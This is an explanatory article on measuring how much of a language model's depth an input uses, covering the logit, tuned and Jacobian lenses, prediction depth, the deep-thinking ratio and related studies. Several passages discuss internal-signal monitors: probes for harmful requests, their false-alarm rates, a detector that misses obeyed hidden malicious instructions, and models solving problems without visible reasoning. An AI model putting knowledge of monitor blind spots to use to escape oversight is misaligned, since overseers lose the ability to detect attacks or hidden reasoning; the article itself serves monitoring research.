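# Measuring how much of a neural network's depth each input uses

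## What it means for an input to use a network's depth

The depth of a neural network is the number of layers it applies one after another. A large language model normally applies all of its layers to every piece of text, whether the next word is obvious or is the last digit of a long sum. But the model's answer may be settled well before the last layer, so researchers ask how much of the depth a particular input uses. They want to know whether harder or riskier inputs use more depth than easy and harmless ones, and if so, whether the difference could help a monitor, which is software that watches a model for attacks, lies or other unusual processing.

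### Layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) studies models that choose each token from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000. At every step, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers: 1,536 of them in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The vector then goes through the layers in order. Kaplan's small models have between 24 and 32 layers, and OpenAI's older GPT-3 has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as its input and adds its own output to it, so that whatever one layer adds stays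 there unless a later layer cancels it. With h_0 for the initial vector and h_l for the stream after l layers, the rule is

h_{l+1} = h_l + (output of the next layer)

That output has two parts. The first comes from attention, which gathers information from the streams of the current token and earlier tokens. Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. The second part comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each token's stream separately after the result of attention has been added to it.

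After the last layer comes the output head. It multiplies the final stream by a large matrix, which yields a score s_i for every token i in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again to produce the next token. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

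Because layers only add to the stream, the final stream is the initial vector plus the sum of all the layer outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to split each token's score into contributions from each part of the network, though a rescaling step before the output head complicates the split a little. The stream also has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so one can apply the output head at a middle layer to see what the model would predict there, a technique known as the logit lens.

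This means a standard transformer cannot run longer on a difficult token. Kaplan puts the rule as "every layer, for every token", so the word "the" in a stock phrase gets as much computation as the final digit of a calculation. "Using more depth" must therefore mean something other than running more layers.

### Readable, needed and executed depth

An input's use of a network's depth can mean three things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing them. *Readable depth* is the layer at which one can read the final prediction from the residual stream. *Needed depth* is the set of layers whose removal or alteration changes the output for a given input. Researchers remove a layer by copying the stream past it unchanged, so that h_{l+1} = h_l. *Executed depth* is the number of layers the computer runs for a token. It varies only in models that can stop before the last layer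 and in looped models, which apply the same block of layers several times.

An invented example shows how the three can differ. Suppose a 32-layer model completes "The capital of Australia is", and the only candidate tokens are "Canberra" and "Sydney". The table gives the score the output head would compute for "Canberra" at each point, minus its score for "Sydney".

| Stream after layer | Lead of "Canberra", full run | Lead with layer 20 removed |
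|---|---|---|
| 12 | +2 | +2 |
| 19 | +1 | +1 |
| 20 | +4 | +1 |
| 32 | +2 | −1 |

In the full run, "Canberra" ranks first from layer 12 to the last layer, so the readable depth is 12. Layer 20 increases its lead by 3 points, and layers 21 to 32 together reduce it by 2.

Removing layer 20 removes the 3 points it adds, and the same loss of 2 then puts "Sydney" ahead. Layer 20 is therefore needed, although the answer was readable eight layers earlier. The full run has an executed depth of 32. Stopping at layer 12 would have given the right answer with less than half the work.

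The arithmetic assumes that the later layers add the same amounts whether or not layer 20 ran. In a real network, they take the altered stream as input and may compensate for the change or increase the error. If two layers add much the same thing, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one layer at a time will wrongly indicate that both can be removed.

Kaplan let small models emit a token from a middle layer whenever a trained readout was confident enough, and counted the token as acceptable if the full model also rated it among the likely ones. Three models each solved all 60 arithmetic word problems at full depth. With early stopping, in the configuration that scored best on acceptability, they solved between 10 and 28. A wrong digit can be a fairly likely token, and one wrong digit spoils the rest of a calculation. A plausible early readout is therefore poor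 evidence that the remaining layers contributed nothing. The experiment doesn't cleanly measure needed depth, though, because stopping early also leaves gaps in the stored states that later tokens draw on.

### Why depth could matter

Within a single pass, information in a transformer moves up from one layer to the next and forward from earlier tokens to later ones, but never down to a lower layer. For example, layer 10 of a later token can use what layer 9 computed for an earlier token, but not what layer 20 computed there. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another in a pass.

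*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a chatbot conversation about Fred, who took out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. The model first gave advice on footwear for a river bank, but when asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, it said this was highly likely. According to the paper, the network works out which kind of bank is meant only at a layer partway up the stack, and the lower layers of later tokens cannot access the result. Newer models make this particular mistake much less often.

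How much the cap limits a network depends on the problem. For example, tracking a ball under one of five cups through a list of eight swaps takes eight dependent steps if the network follows the swaps in order. But the network could merge neighbouring swaps into four combined moves, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. In general, merging n swaps this way takes about log2 n rounds, so doubling the number of swaps adds only one round.

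*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers can solve a class of problems that includes this one if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under a standard conjecture, no fixed depth is enough for inputs of every length. The paper's construction handles sequences of up to 107 tokens with 32 layers and up to 440,000 with 80. The proof guarantees that suitable weights exist, but a trained model may do better or worse. In the paper's training experiments, the depth models needed closely matched the theory.

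Most complexity theorists believe that other problems have no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one that takes the same total work. In the easy puzzles, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so more processors help. This kind of work is wide. In the hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra processors do little. This kind of work is deep, and it is the only kind the cap limits. Liu and colleagues note that their argument concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most instances that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may need far fewer steps.

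A model can do more serial computation than a single pass allows by writing out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"), because each new token goes back in at the bottom and gets its own full pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that in a transformer this is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. A 32-layer model that writes a hundred tokens can therefore run about 3,200 layers of computation in sequence. Each token, chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000, carries at most about 17 bits. Even so, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth with T written steps can solve any problem that a logic circuit with T gates can solve.

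Looped models loosen the cap on depth without writing out intermediate steps. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that OpenAI uses loops in part of Astra, so not every leading model is a standard transformer. But looping alone does not make executed depth informative about the input, because a model that runs four loops for every token also has a fixed executed depth.

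All this gives a reason to expect that some inputs need more depth, but it does not establish that trained models use more depth on those inputs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that deeper models generally score better across 132 base models. However, a deeper model could score better by doing the same work in smaller steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, define depth use as adaptive if the effective depth behind an output scales with the difficulty of the task. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary models use depth adaptively.

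### What counts as hard

The dispute is partly over what "difficulty" means. Theoretical arguments suggest defining it as the number of reasoning steps a problem requires. Curth and colleagues control this number directly with short family stories. If Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, then working out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter takes two links, or hops. Their main tests use up to ten hops and ask for a one-token answer, so the network has to combine the links without written reasoning.

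Csordás and colleagues also use the difficulty levels that come with MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. These levels are a less reliable guide to depth, because a problem may be rated hard when it needs an obscure fact or a lot of routine work, neither of which requires a long chain of dependent steps.

In a third sense, an input is hard for a model if the model tends to get it wrong. These inputs differ from model to model, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. If predictions settle in later layers for long problems than for short ones, the model may be working through more steps, or it may just be failing more often on the long problems. This is one reason Curth and colleagues track accuracy separately from the number of hops.

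Finally, the next token may be hard to predict, which depends little on how difficult the task is. With a readout halfway up a 28-layer model, Kaplan could emit 96 percent of tokens early for arithmetic word problems but only 22 percent for English explanations of everyday things, at the same standard of acceptability. This is probably because worked sums follow a formula, while many different words could continue an explanation. A measure that tracks unpredictability would rank the explanations as the deeper task.

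### What a monitor would need

An input's risk also differs from its difficulty. A request for help with a crime can be short and simple, and the argument about serial steps doesn't imply that it needs more layers. Any link between risk and depth would need another explanation. One possibility, which needs testing, is that training a model to refuse makes refusing and complying compete as continuations, so that one becomes dominant only in later layers.

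Measuring depth use is of practical interest for monitoring, which now relies heavily on models' written reasoning. If models write less down, signals from inside the network become more valuable. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that Astra appears able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

Researchers usually get such a signal from a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. To build one for harmful requests, they run labelled examples through the model, record the residual stream h at a chosen layer, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They then test it on fresh examples. A good result shows that the information is present at that layer but, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses, not that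 the model uses it. Only an intervention can show that the model needs the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also relays a warning that a more complex probe may pick up features on which the network never relies.

Researchers commonly score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

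AUROC doesn't account for how rare attacks are, which matters a great deal for a monitor. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a detector that catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other requests will raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A depth measure also usually reduces the whole stack to one number, whereas a plain probe can use every entry of the stream, so the measure is worth adding only if it catches cases the probe misses or takes much less compute to run.

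## How to read a prediction out of the middle of a network

To measure readable depth, researchers use a tool called a lens to turn the residual stream at a middle layer into a prediction, which they compare with the model's final prediction. Different lenses give different predictions from the same stream, and researchers also use different rules for deciding when a prediction has appeared. A statement such as "the answer appears at layer 20" therefore means little unless the reader knows which lens and rule were used.

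### The logit lens

The simplest lens, the logit lens, comes from a blog post about GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The version of GPT-2 in the post has 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. One takes the stream h_l after layer l, rescales it as the model does before its output head, multiplies it by the output matrix W and applies softmax:

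p_l = softmax(W · norm(h_l))

Here norm is the rescaling step and p_l is the readout at layer l, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model has L layers, so p_L is its actual prediction. The final stream equals h_l plus everything the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the shortcut of applying the output head to h_l alone treats those additions as zero.

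On GPT-2, the readouts made sense after the very early layers, which often gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top. For example, in the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the words "model with 175" come before "billion". The readout there was "million" at first and a comma in later layers, which was also GPT-2's final (wrong) prediction.

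One of the examples is a reason for caution about using depth as a measure of difficulty. In the first sentence of a short text, the phrase "when people say" comes before "plasma". The second sentence repeats the phrase, and GPT-2 correctly continues with "plasma". The simple rule "repeat what came before" would give the answer, but "plasma" reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers.

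The architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will work. A network could rotate the stream at every layer and undo the rotations at the end, which would leave its outputs unchanged but make the readouts from its middle layers meaningless. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing to learn. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and some later models proved much harder to read.

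### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. In BLOOM and a small version of OPT, which are also open models, the top token at more than half of the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible continuation.

They also found that the logit lens is biased: averaged over a large amount of text, it gives some tokens far more probability than the final layer does. They measured the bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

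KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log2(p(v)/q(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it grows when q gives too little probability to tokens that p favours. For GPT-Neo the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average final predictions of two models from the Pythia family, one of them 75 times larger than the other, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

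The tuned lens corrects two faults. First, the later layers' additions are not zero on average, so the lens adds a constant vector b_l to stand in for them. Second, the coordinates drift. At some layers a few entries of the stream start to vary enormously, and the pattern of correlations among the other entries changes gradually with depth. A matrix A_l translates the coordinates of layer l into those the output head expects:

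p_l = softmax(W · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Researchers fit A_l and b_l by running the unchanged model on ordinary text and adjusting them until p_l is as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's final prediction. This needs no labelled data, because the model's own output is the target. Training starts from the logit lens, with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, and Belrose and colleagues ran it for only 250 steps. The method reuses the model's output matrix, so at GPT-2's size each layer needs about 2.6 million new numbers instead of the 80 million in a new output matrix.

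In every model family tested, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. Another experiment tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. Erasing the directions in the stream that most affected the lens tended to change the model's own output disproportionately too. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, which matters for anyone monitoring a model through repeated updates.

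### Prediction depth

Measuring depth from the readouts at every layer requires a rule for which layer counts as the one where the network reaches its prediction. The first layer with the right answer is a poor choice, because the readout may change in later layers.

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) proposed a stricter rule for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose internal vectors are closest to that of a given image, and take the most common label among them as the layer's prediction. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this prediction matches the network's final classification and keeps matching it at every later layer. For example, if the final classification is "dog" and the predictions at layers 1 to 6 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog, the prediction depth is 4 rather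 than 2, because the prediction changes back to cat at layer 3.

The definition compares the votes with the network's own answer, even when that answer is wrong, so it measures when the network settles on an answer rather than accuracy. Baldock and colleagues found that an image's prediction depth was highly consistent when they retrained a network from a different random start, and fairly consistent between similar architectures.

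For language models, researchers replace the vote with a lens and the label with the top token. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, use this version, which one can write as

prediction depth = the smallest l such that p_k and p_L have the same top token for every k from l to L

The rule depends only on which token ranks first. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 31 and 30 percent, a tiny change in the last layer can swap them and give the maximum prediction depth, even though the distribution has hardly changed. A token can also lead with 10 percent from layer 5 onward and rise to 99 percent by the end without affecting the measure.

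### Settling depth and the deep-thinking ratio

A measure that compares whole distributions avoids the problem with ties. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the logit lens and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the readout at each layer and the final prediction:

D_l = H((p_L + p_l)/2) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(p_l)

where H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log2 p(v) is the entropy of a distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. Unlike the KL divergence, D_l is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit. It is 0 at the last layer by definition.

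The settling depth c of a token is the first layer at which the lowest divergence so far is at most a threshold g:

c = the smallest l such that min(D_1, …, D_l) ≤ g

A token counts as "deep-thinking" if c is at least ρL, rounded up to a whole layer. The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) of a generated text is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking. Chen and colleagues set g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. In the 36-layer model GPT-OSS-120B, 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, so a token is deep-thinking if it settles in one of layers 31 to 36. If 30 of an answer's 200 tokens do so, its DTR is 0.15.

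A threshold of 0.5 is fairly loose. If the final layer is certain of a token, a middle layer that gives this token 30 percent has a divergence of 0.49 and already counts as settled. Raising g makes tokens settle earlier and so lowers the DTR. Lowering ρ adds layers to the deep range, so the DTR can only rise or stay the same. (The paper describes the effect of ρ the other way round, which contradicts its own formula.)

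Chen and colleagues mainly use DTR to predict whether an answer is correct, and the results depend heavily on the choice of distance. On one set of competition problems, the correlation between DTR and accuracy was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.70 with the KL divergence. They suspect the KL version is numerically unstable because early readouts spread probability over many tokens to which the final layer gives almost none. A third version, which measures the angle between the streams directly, without a lens, gave a correlation of 0.63.

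They also warn that DTR may not be comparable between models, or even between settings of one model. When they told GPT-OSS-120B to reason longer, its accuracy rose and its DTR fell. They suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens and does less on each.

### A worked example

The table follows one token through an invented network with 10 layers.

| Layer | Divergence from final prediction (bits) | Lowest so far | Same top token as final layer? |
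|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | no |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | no |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | no |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | no |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | no |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.45 | no |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The deep range begins at layer 9, because 0.85 × 10 is 8.5. Under the published rule, the token settles at layer 4, where the divergence first falls below 0.5, so it counts as shallow. But the readout then moves away from the final prediction, and a different token ranks first for three layers. If the rule required the divergence to stay at or below 0.5, the token would settle at layer 9 and count as deep. Its prediction depth is 8, because the top token matches the final prediction from layer 8 onward.

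Chen and colleagues say they take the running minimum to enforce a strict notion of settling, but removing it would not change any settling depth, because the running minimum and the divergence itself first reach 0.5 at the same layer. DTR therefore counts only tokens whose readout never comes close to the final prediction before the last layers. It misses tokens that come close, move away and return, even though the paper introduces deep-thinking tokens as those whose predictions are significantly revised in deeper layers. How much this matters depends on how often real tokens behave like the one in the table, and computing both versions would show how often they do.

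### The Jacobian lens

The logit and tuned lenses both read out a prediction of the next token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced a lens that reads other information in the stream, such as the intermediate results of a calculation. According to a plain-language account by their employer, Anthropic, for each word the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word at some point.

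It does so by measuring the effect of small nudges. Suppose that adding 0.01 to the third entry of the stream at layer l raises the seventh entry of the final stream by 0.02. The ratio is 2. A Jacobian is the matrix of all such ratios, one for each pair of entries. The ratios depend on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over a thousand text samples. They also average over positions, including the effect of a nudge at one token on the final streams of later tokens. With J_l for the averaged matrix, the readout is

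p_l = softmax(W · norm(J_l h_l))

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

The formula is similar to the tuned lens's, but the matrix has a different meaning. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, compares the tuned lens to a regression that predicts the final layer's contents from the stream. That prediction includes whatever the later layers usually go on to compute. A tiny nudge doesn't set off that further processing, so its effect mostly reflects what the stream already contains.

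| Lens | Step before the output head | Source of the correction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | none | none | What would the model predict if the later layers added nothing? |
| Tuned | A_l h_l + b_l | training to match the final prediction | Which final prediction does a stream like this usually lead to? |
| Jacobian | J_l h_l | average effect of small nudges | What does this stream make the model more likely to say, now or later? |

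Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, renumbering its layers from 0 to 100. In one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of Mars. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave only meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward and never ranked "Mars" first. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered the most steps and the tuned lens the fewest.

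The lenses rank differently when predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was the most accurate at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was the least accurate, doing worse than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. This makes it a poor basis for measuring prediction depth or settling depth. Those measures need the current best guess at the next token, and the Jacobian lens may show an intermediate step instead.

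The outside review reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer still expects the Jacobian lens to produce false positives and to miss some concepts, including any that no single token can express. The reviewer also notes that most of the measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions of the Jacobian lens that count only effects on the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens.

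### What a readout cannot show

A lens may fail to read information that is already present, so a late readout doesn't prove that the information arrived late. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimLens*, tested this with multiple-choice science questions. At a chosen layer, they discarded the streams of all tokens except the first and last, and ran just these two through the remaining layers. With this readout, accuracy rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model's by layer 18. With the logit lens, accuracy on the same questions in the same model began to rise only at layer 21, seven layers later.

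The earlier figure shows only that by about layer 18, the last token no longer requires information from the rest of the question. It doesn't establish when the model chooses an answer, because SimLens runs all the remaining layers on the last token, and those layers may contribute much to the choice.

Even lenses of the same kind give different predictions. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained lenses for models from GPT-2 up to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. To use fewer resources, they replaced the full matrix A_l with a simpler one that has far fewer adjustable numbers. On the smallest GPT-2, their recommended lens gave the same top token as a full tuned lens 89 percent of the time at the last layer but only 57 percent at the first. A larger version, with as many adjustable numbers as the full lens, matched the model's final predictions equally well, but the two still gave different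 top tokens about one time in five, averaged over layers. Prediction depth depends only on the top token, so a difference of a layer or two between inputs could come from the lens, especially in the lower layers.

Trained lenses can also err in the other direction and show an answer before the model has computed it. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early layers to predict what kind of token will come and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. If the stream shows only that the answer should be a colour, the lens may output "red". If the model's answer is also "red", the readout matches it from that layer on, and the prediction depth is too low. The error would be largest for common answers, so a study could find that questions with common answers use less depth even if all the questions use the same depth.

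In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, none of the three lenses gave a meaningful readout. The tuned lens scored better than the logit lens there, but nearly all of the difference came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every input. The better score therefore reflects which tokens are common in general, not the text at hand.

Another problem is that the last layers may only adjust how confident the prediction is. Gurnee and colleagues left out the final layer when they computed the Jacobian for Sonnet 4.5, since including it sometimes added noise. They suggest that this layer specialises in calibration, which means matching the predicted probabilities to how often each token comes next. Suppose a token leads with 25 percent probability from layer 4 to layer 8 of a 10-layer network, and layer 9 then raises it to nearly 100 percent. Its prediction depth is 4, because the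 model's first choice never changes after that layer. But the divergence at 25 percent is 0.55, just above the threshold, so its settling depth is 9 and it counts as a deep-thinking token. A high DTR can therefore reflect late changes in the model's first choice or only late gains in confidence.

A lens can show something most clearly at one place in a network while the model uses it at another. Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked six kinds of location inside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by how many toxic words their lenses showed there. They then subtracted a "toxicity" direction at each and measured how toxic the generated text was. The lenses showed the least toxicity at the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, yet changing those outputs made the text less toxic than changing any other location did. The inputs to the same blocks scored high on the lens, but changing them made the text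 more toxic. The rank correlation between visibility and effect was −0.43, which means little with only six items, but the two feed-forward results suggest that a lens is not a reliable guide to where to intervene. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports a similar result for the Jacobian lens on two open models. A detector built on the lens's readouts was better at spotting hidden malicious instructions that the model ignored than ones it obeyed.

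## Where predictions settle on easy and hard inputs

Several groups have used readouts like these to test whether predictions settle later on harder inputs. They mostly observe networks without changing them, so their results concern readable depth rather than needed depth. Their results partly disagree, and they measure difficulty in different ways, for example by human ratings, the model's error rate or the kind of word that comes next.

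### Image classifiers

Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on four standard collections of small images. In ResNet18, the average prediction depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, followed by house numbers, then ten classes of animals and vehicles, and was highest for a collection with 100 classes. A person would probably rank the tasks by difficulty in about the same order. Mislabelled and visually confusing images also had higher prediction depths than typical ones.

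The comparison of depth with reliability used 250 copies of ResNet18, each trained on a random 90 percent of the images, so each image was left out of the training of about 25 copies. When an image had a low average depth, nearly all of those copies put it in the same class. When the depth was high, the class often depended on the copy's random start and on which other images it had trained on. Predictions with a low depth were also more often correct. In a separate test, an image's depth in one network predicted how much 24 other networks would agree on its class.

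Depth was closely tied to confidence as well. For one type of network, the correlation between an image's depth and the gap between its top two scores was −0.70. The correlation with the smallest change to the image that would alter its classification was −0.69. Baldock and colleagues then trained a network with an objective that gives no reward for confident scores. The average gap between the top two scores fell from about 16 to 0.0002, and images of the same class came together only in the last layers. The task was no harder than before, so prediction depth can change a great deal for reasons that have nothing to do with difficulty. (The new training also used a different optimisation method, so one can't put the whole change down to confidence.)

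A prediction with a low depth can still be wrong. For example, a bird in flight against a blue background may look like an aeroplane. When the training data contained no such images, the networks settled on a class early and were nearly always wrong. A monitor that flagged only predictions that settled late would miss these mistakes.

For other images, predictions favoured the right class in the middle layers but moved away from it in the later layers. On the 100 clearest cases, a vote among similar training images at layer 4 was right 98 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the full network. But finding these cases requires knowing how the network treats the image when it trains on the correct label, so this method doesn't work on new images.

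### Common words, rare words and facts

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open language models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded the top token at every layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia made up more than 75 percent of the top tokens at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80 percent of these early predictions changed by the last layer. First-layer predictions outside the thousand most frequent tokens changed nearly every time.

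Gupta and colleagues then grouped the predictions by part of speech. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank in the readout at about layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it near layer 20. They conclude that models use their depth according to the complexity of the prediction.

Part of this result has a simpler explanation. If an early readout nearly always gives the same few common words, whatever the input, it will match the final prediction whenever that prediction is one of them. "The" would then have a low depth because it is the default guess, even if the network has not processed the sentence at all.

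Gupta and colleagues checked whether their lens creates the bias towards common words. The average probability it gave each token in the early layers matched the average at the final layer, but a lens that gave the average distribution for every input would also pass this test. In a better check, they retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, which suggests that the preference comes from the model. The pattern disappears with the logit lens, whose early guesses are mostly rare tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers.

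The study also looked at facts whose answers take several tokens, such as "New York City" after "The Statue of Liberty is located in". For three-token answers that Pythia-6.9B got right, the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Single-token answers took about 15 layers. Gupta and colleagues think the first token is hard because it sets the direction for the whole answer. The first token is also the least predictable, since someone who has read "New York" can guess "City" without knowing where the statue is. When the models gave a wrong fact, the first token still tended to settle latest, but multi-token answers did not take more layers than single-token ones.

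### The deep-thinking ratio and correct answers

Chen and colleagues tested DTR on long written solutions rather than single words. They used eight model variants: two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, each at low, medium and high reasoning levels, plus DeepSeek-R1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The questions came from three mathematics competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

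For each question, they sampled 25 answers, computed the DTR of each, and sorted the answers into five equal bins by DTR. They then found the accuracy in each bin and calculated the correlation between DTR and accuracy across the bins. Eight variants and four benchmarks give 32 correlations. The average was 0.687, and all but two were positive.

The paper compared DTR with measures that use only the model's output. The best of these was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability. Its average correlation with accuracy was 0.605. Answer length had an average correlation of −0.594, so longer answers tended to be wrong more often.

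DTR's lead is less solid than these averages suggest. It had a higher correlation than self-certainty in 20 of the 32 settings, but the two averages are nearly equal without the two settings in which self-certainty had a correlation of about −0.5. Among all the measures compared, including a simple preference for short answers, DTR had the highest correlation in 11 settings. Results also varied a lot between similar benchmarks. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the correlation was 0.911 on HMMT 2025 and −0.657 on AIME 2024.

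### Problems with the correlation

A correlation across five bins is easy to misread. With only five points, it has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5 percent significance test, and 12 of the 32 correlations do. Averaging within bins also removes most of the variation between answers. For example, if accuracy rises from 50 to 52, 54, 56 and 58 percent over five evenly spaced bins, the correlation across bins is 1, but the correlation between an answer's bin and whether the answer is right is only about 0.06.

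The bigger problem is that the bins mix answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question 25 times each. It gets the easy question right 20 times, and all 25 answers to that question have DTRs between 0.18 and 0.22. It gets the hard question right 5 times, with DTRs between 0.10 and 0.14. Suppose also that DTR is unrelated to correctness among answers to the same question.

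If all 50 answers are sorted by DTR into five bins, the lowest two bins contain only answers to the hard question, and 20 percent of those are correct. The middle bin is split evenly between the two questions and is 50 percent correct. The top two contain only answers to the easy question and are 80 percent correct. The correlation between DTR and accuracy across the bins is about 0.98, even though DTR doesn't help choose between two answers to the same question. In this example a high DTR goes with the easier question, the opposite of what one would expect if harder inputs used more depth.

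The published correlations can't rule this out, because accuracy in a bin depends both on which questions are in it and on how well the model answered them. The correlations therefore don't show that hard questions use more depth, and hard questions could have a lower DTR. Testing whether DTR is linked to difficulty would require a separate measure of difficulty, such as the number of reasoning steps that Curth and colleagues control in their family stories.

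DTR is a share of tokens, so adding easily predicted tokens to an answer lowers its DTR. Chen and colleagues print two answers from GPT-OSS-120B to the same geometry problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a DTR of 19.0 percent, and the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a DTR of 13.9 percent. The wrong answer therefore contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710. If DTR measures effort, the wrong answer took more than five times as much in total. In 29 of the 32 settings, longer answers were less accurate, and the DTR correlations don't hold length constant, so some of the link between DTR and accuracy may come from length alone.

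DTR also falls when GPT-OSS-120B reasons for longer, which supports the same conclusion. Higher DTR goes with better answers within a single reasoning level, but with worse answers across levels. A monitor that treated a fall in DTR as a fall in effort would therefore be wrong whenever the user had asked the model to think for longer.

### Choosing among answers to the same question

A second experiment compares answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues sampled 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest DTR, and took a majority vote among those. They compared this with votes among all 48 answers and among the half with the highest self-certainty. To save computation, they calculated both scores from the first 50 tokens of each answer, then stopped generating the rejected answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

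| Model and benchmark | All 48 answers | Half with highest DTR | Half with highest self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 91.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
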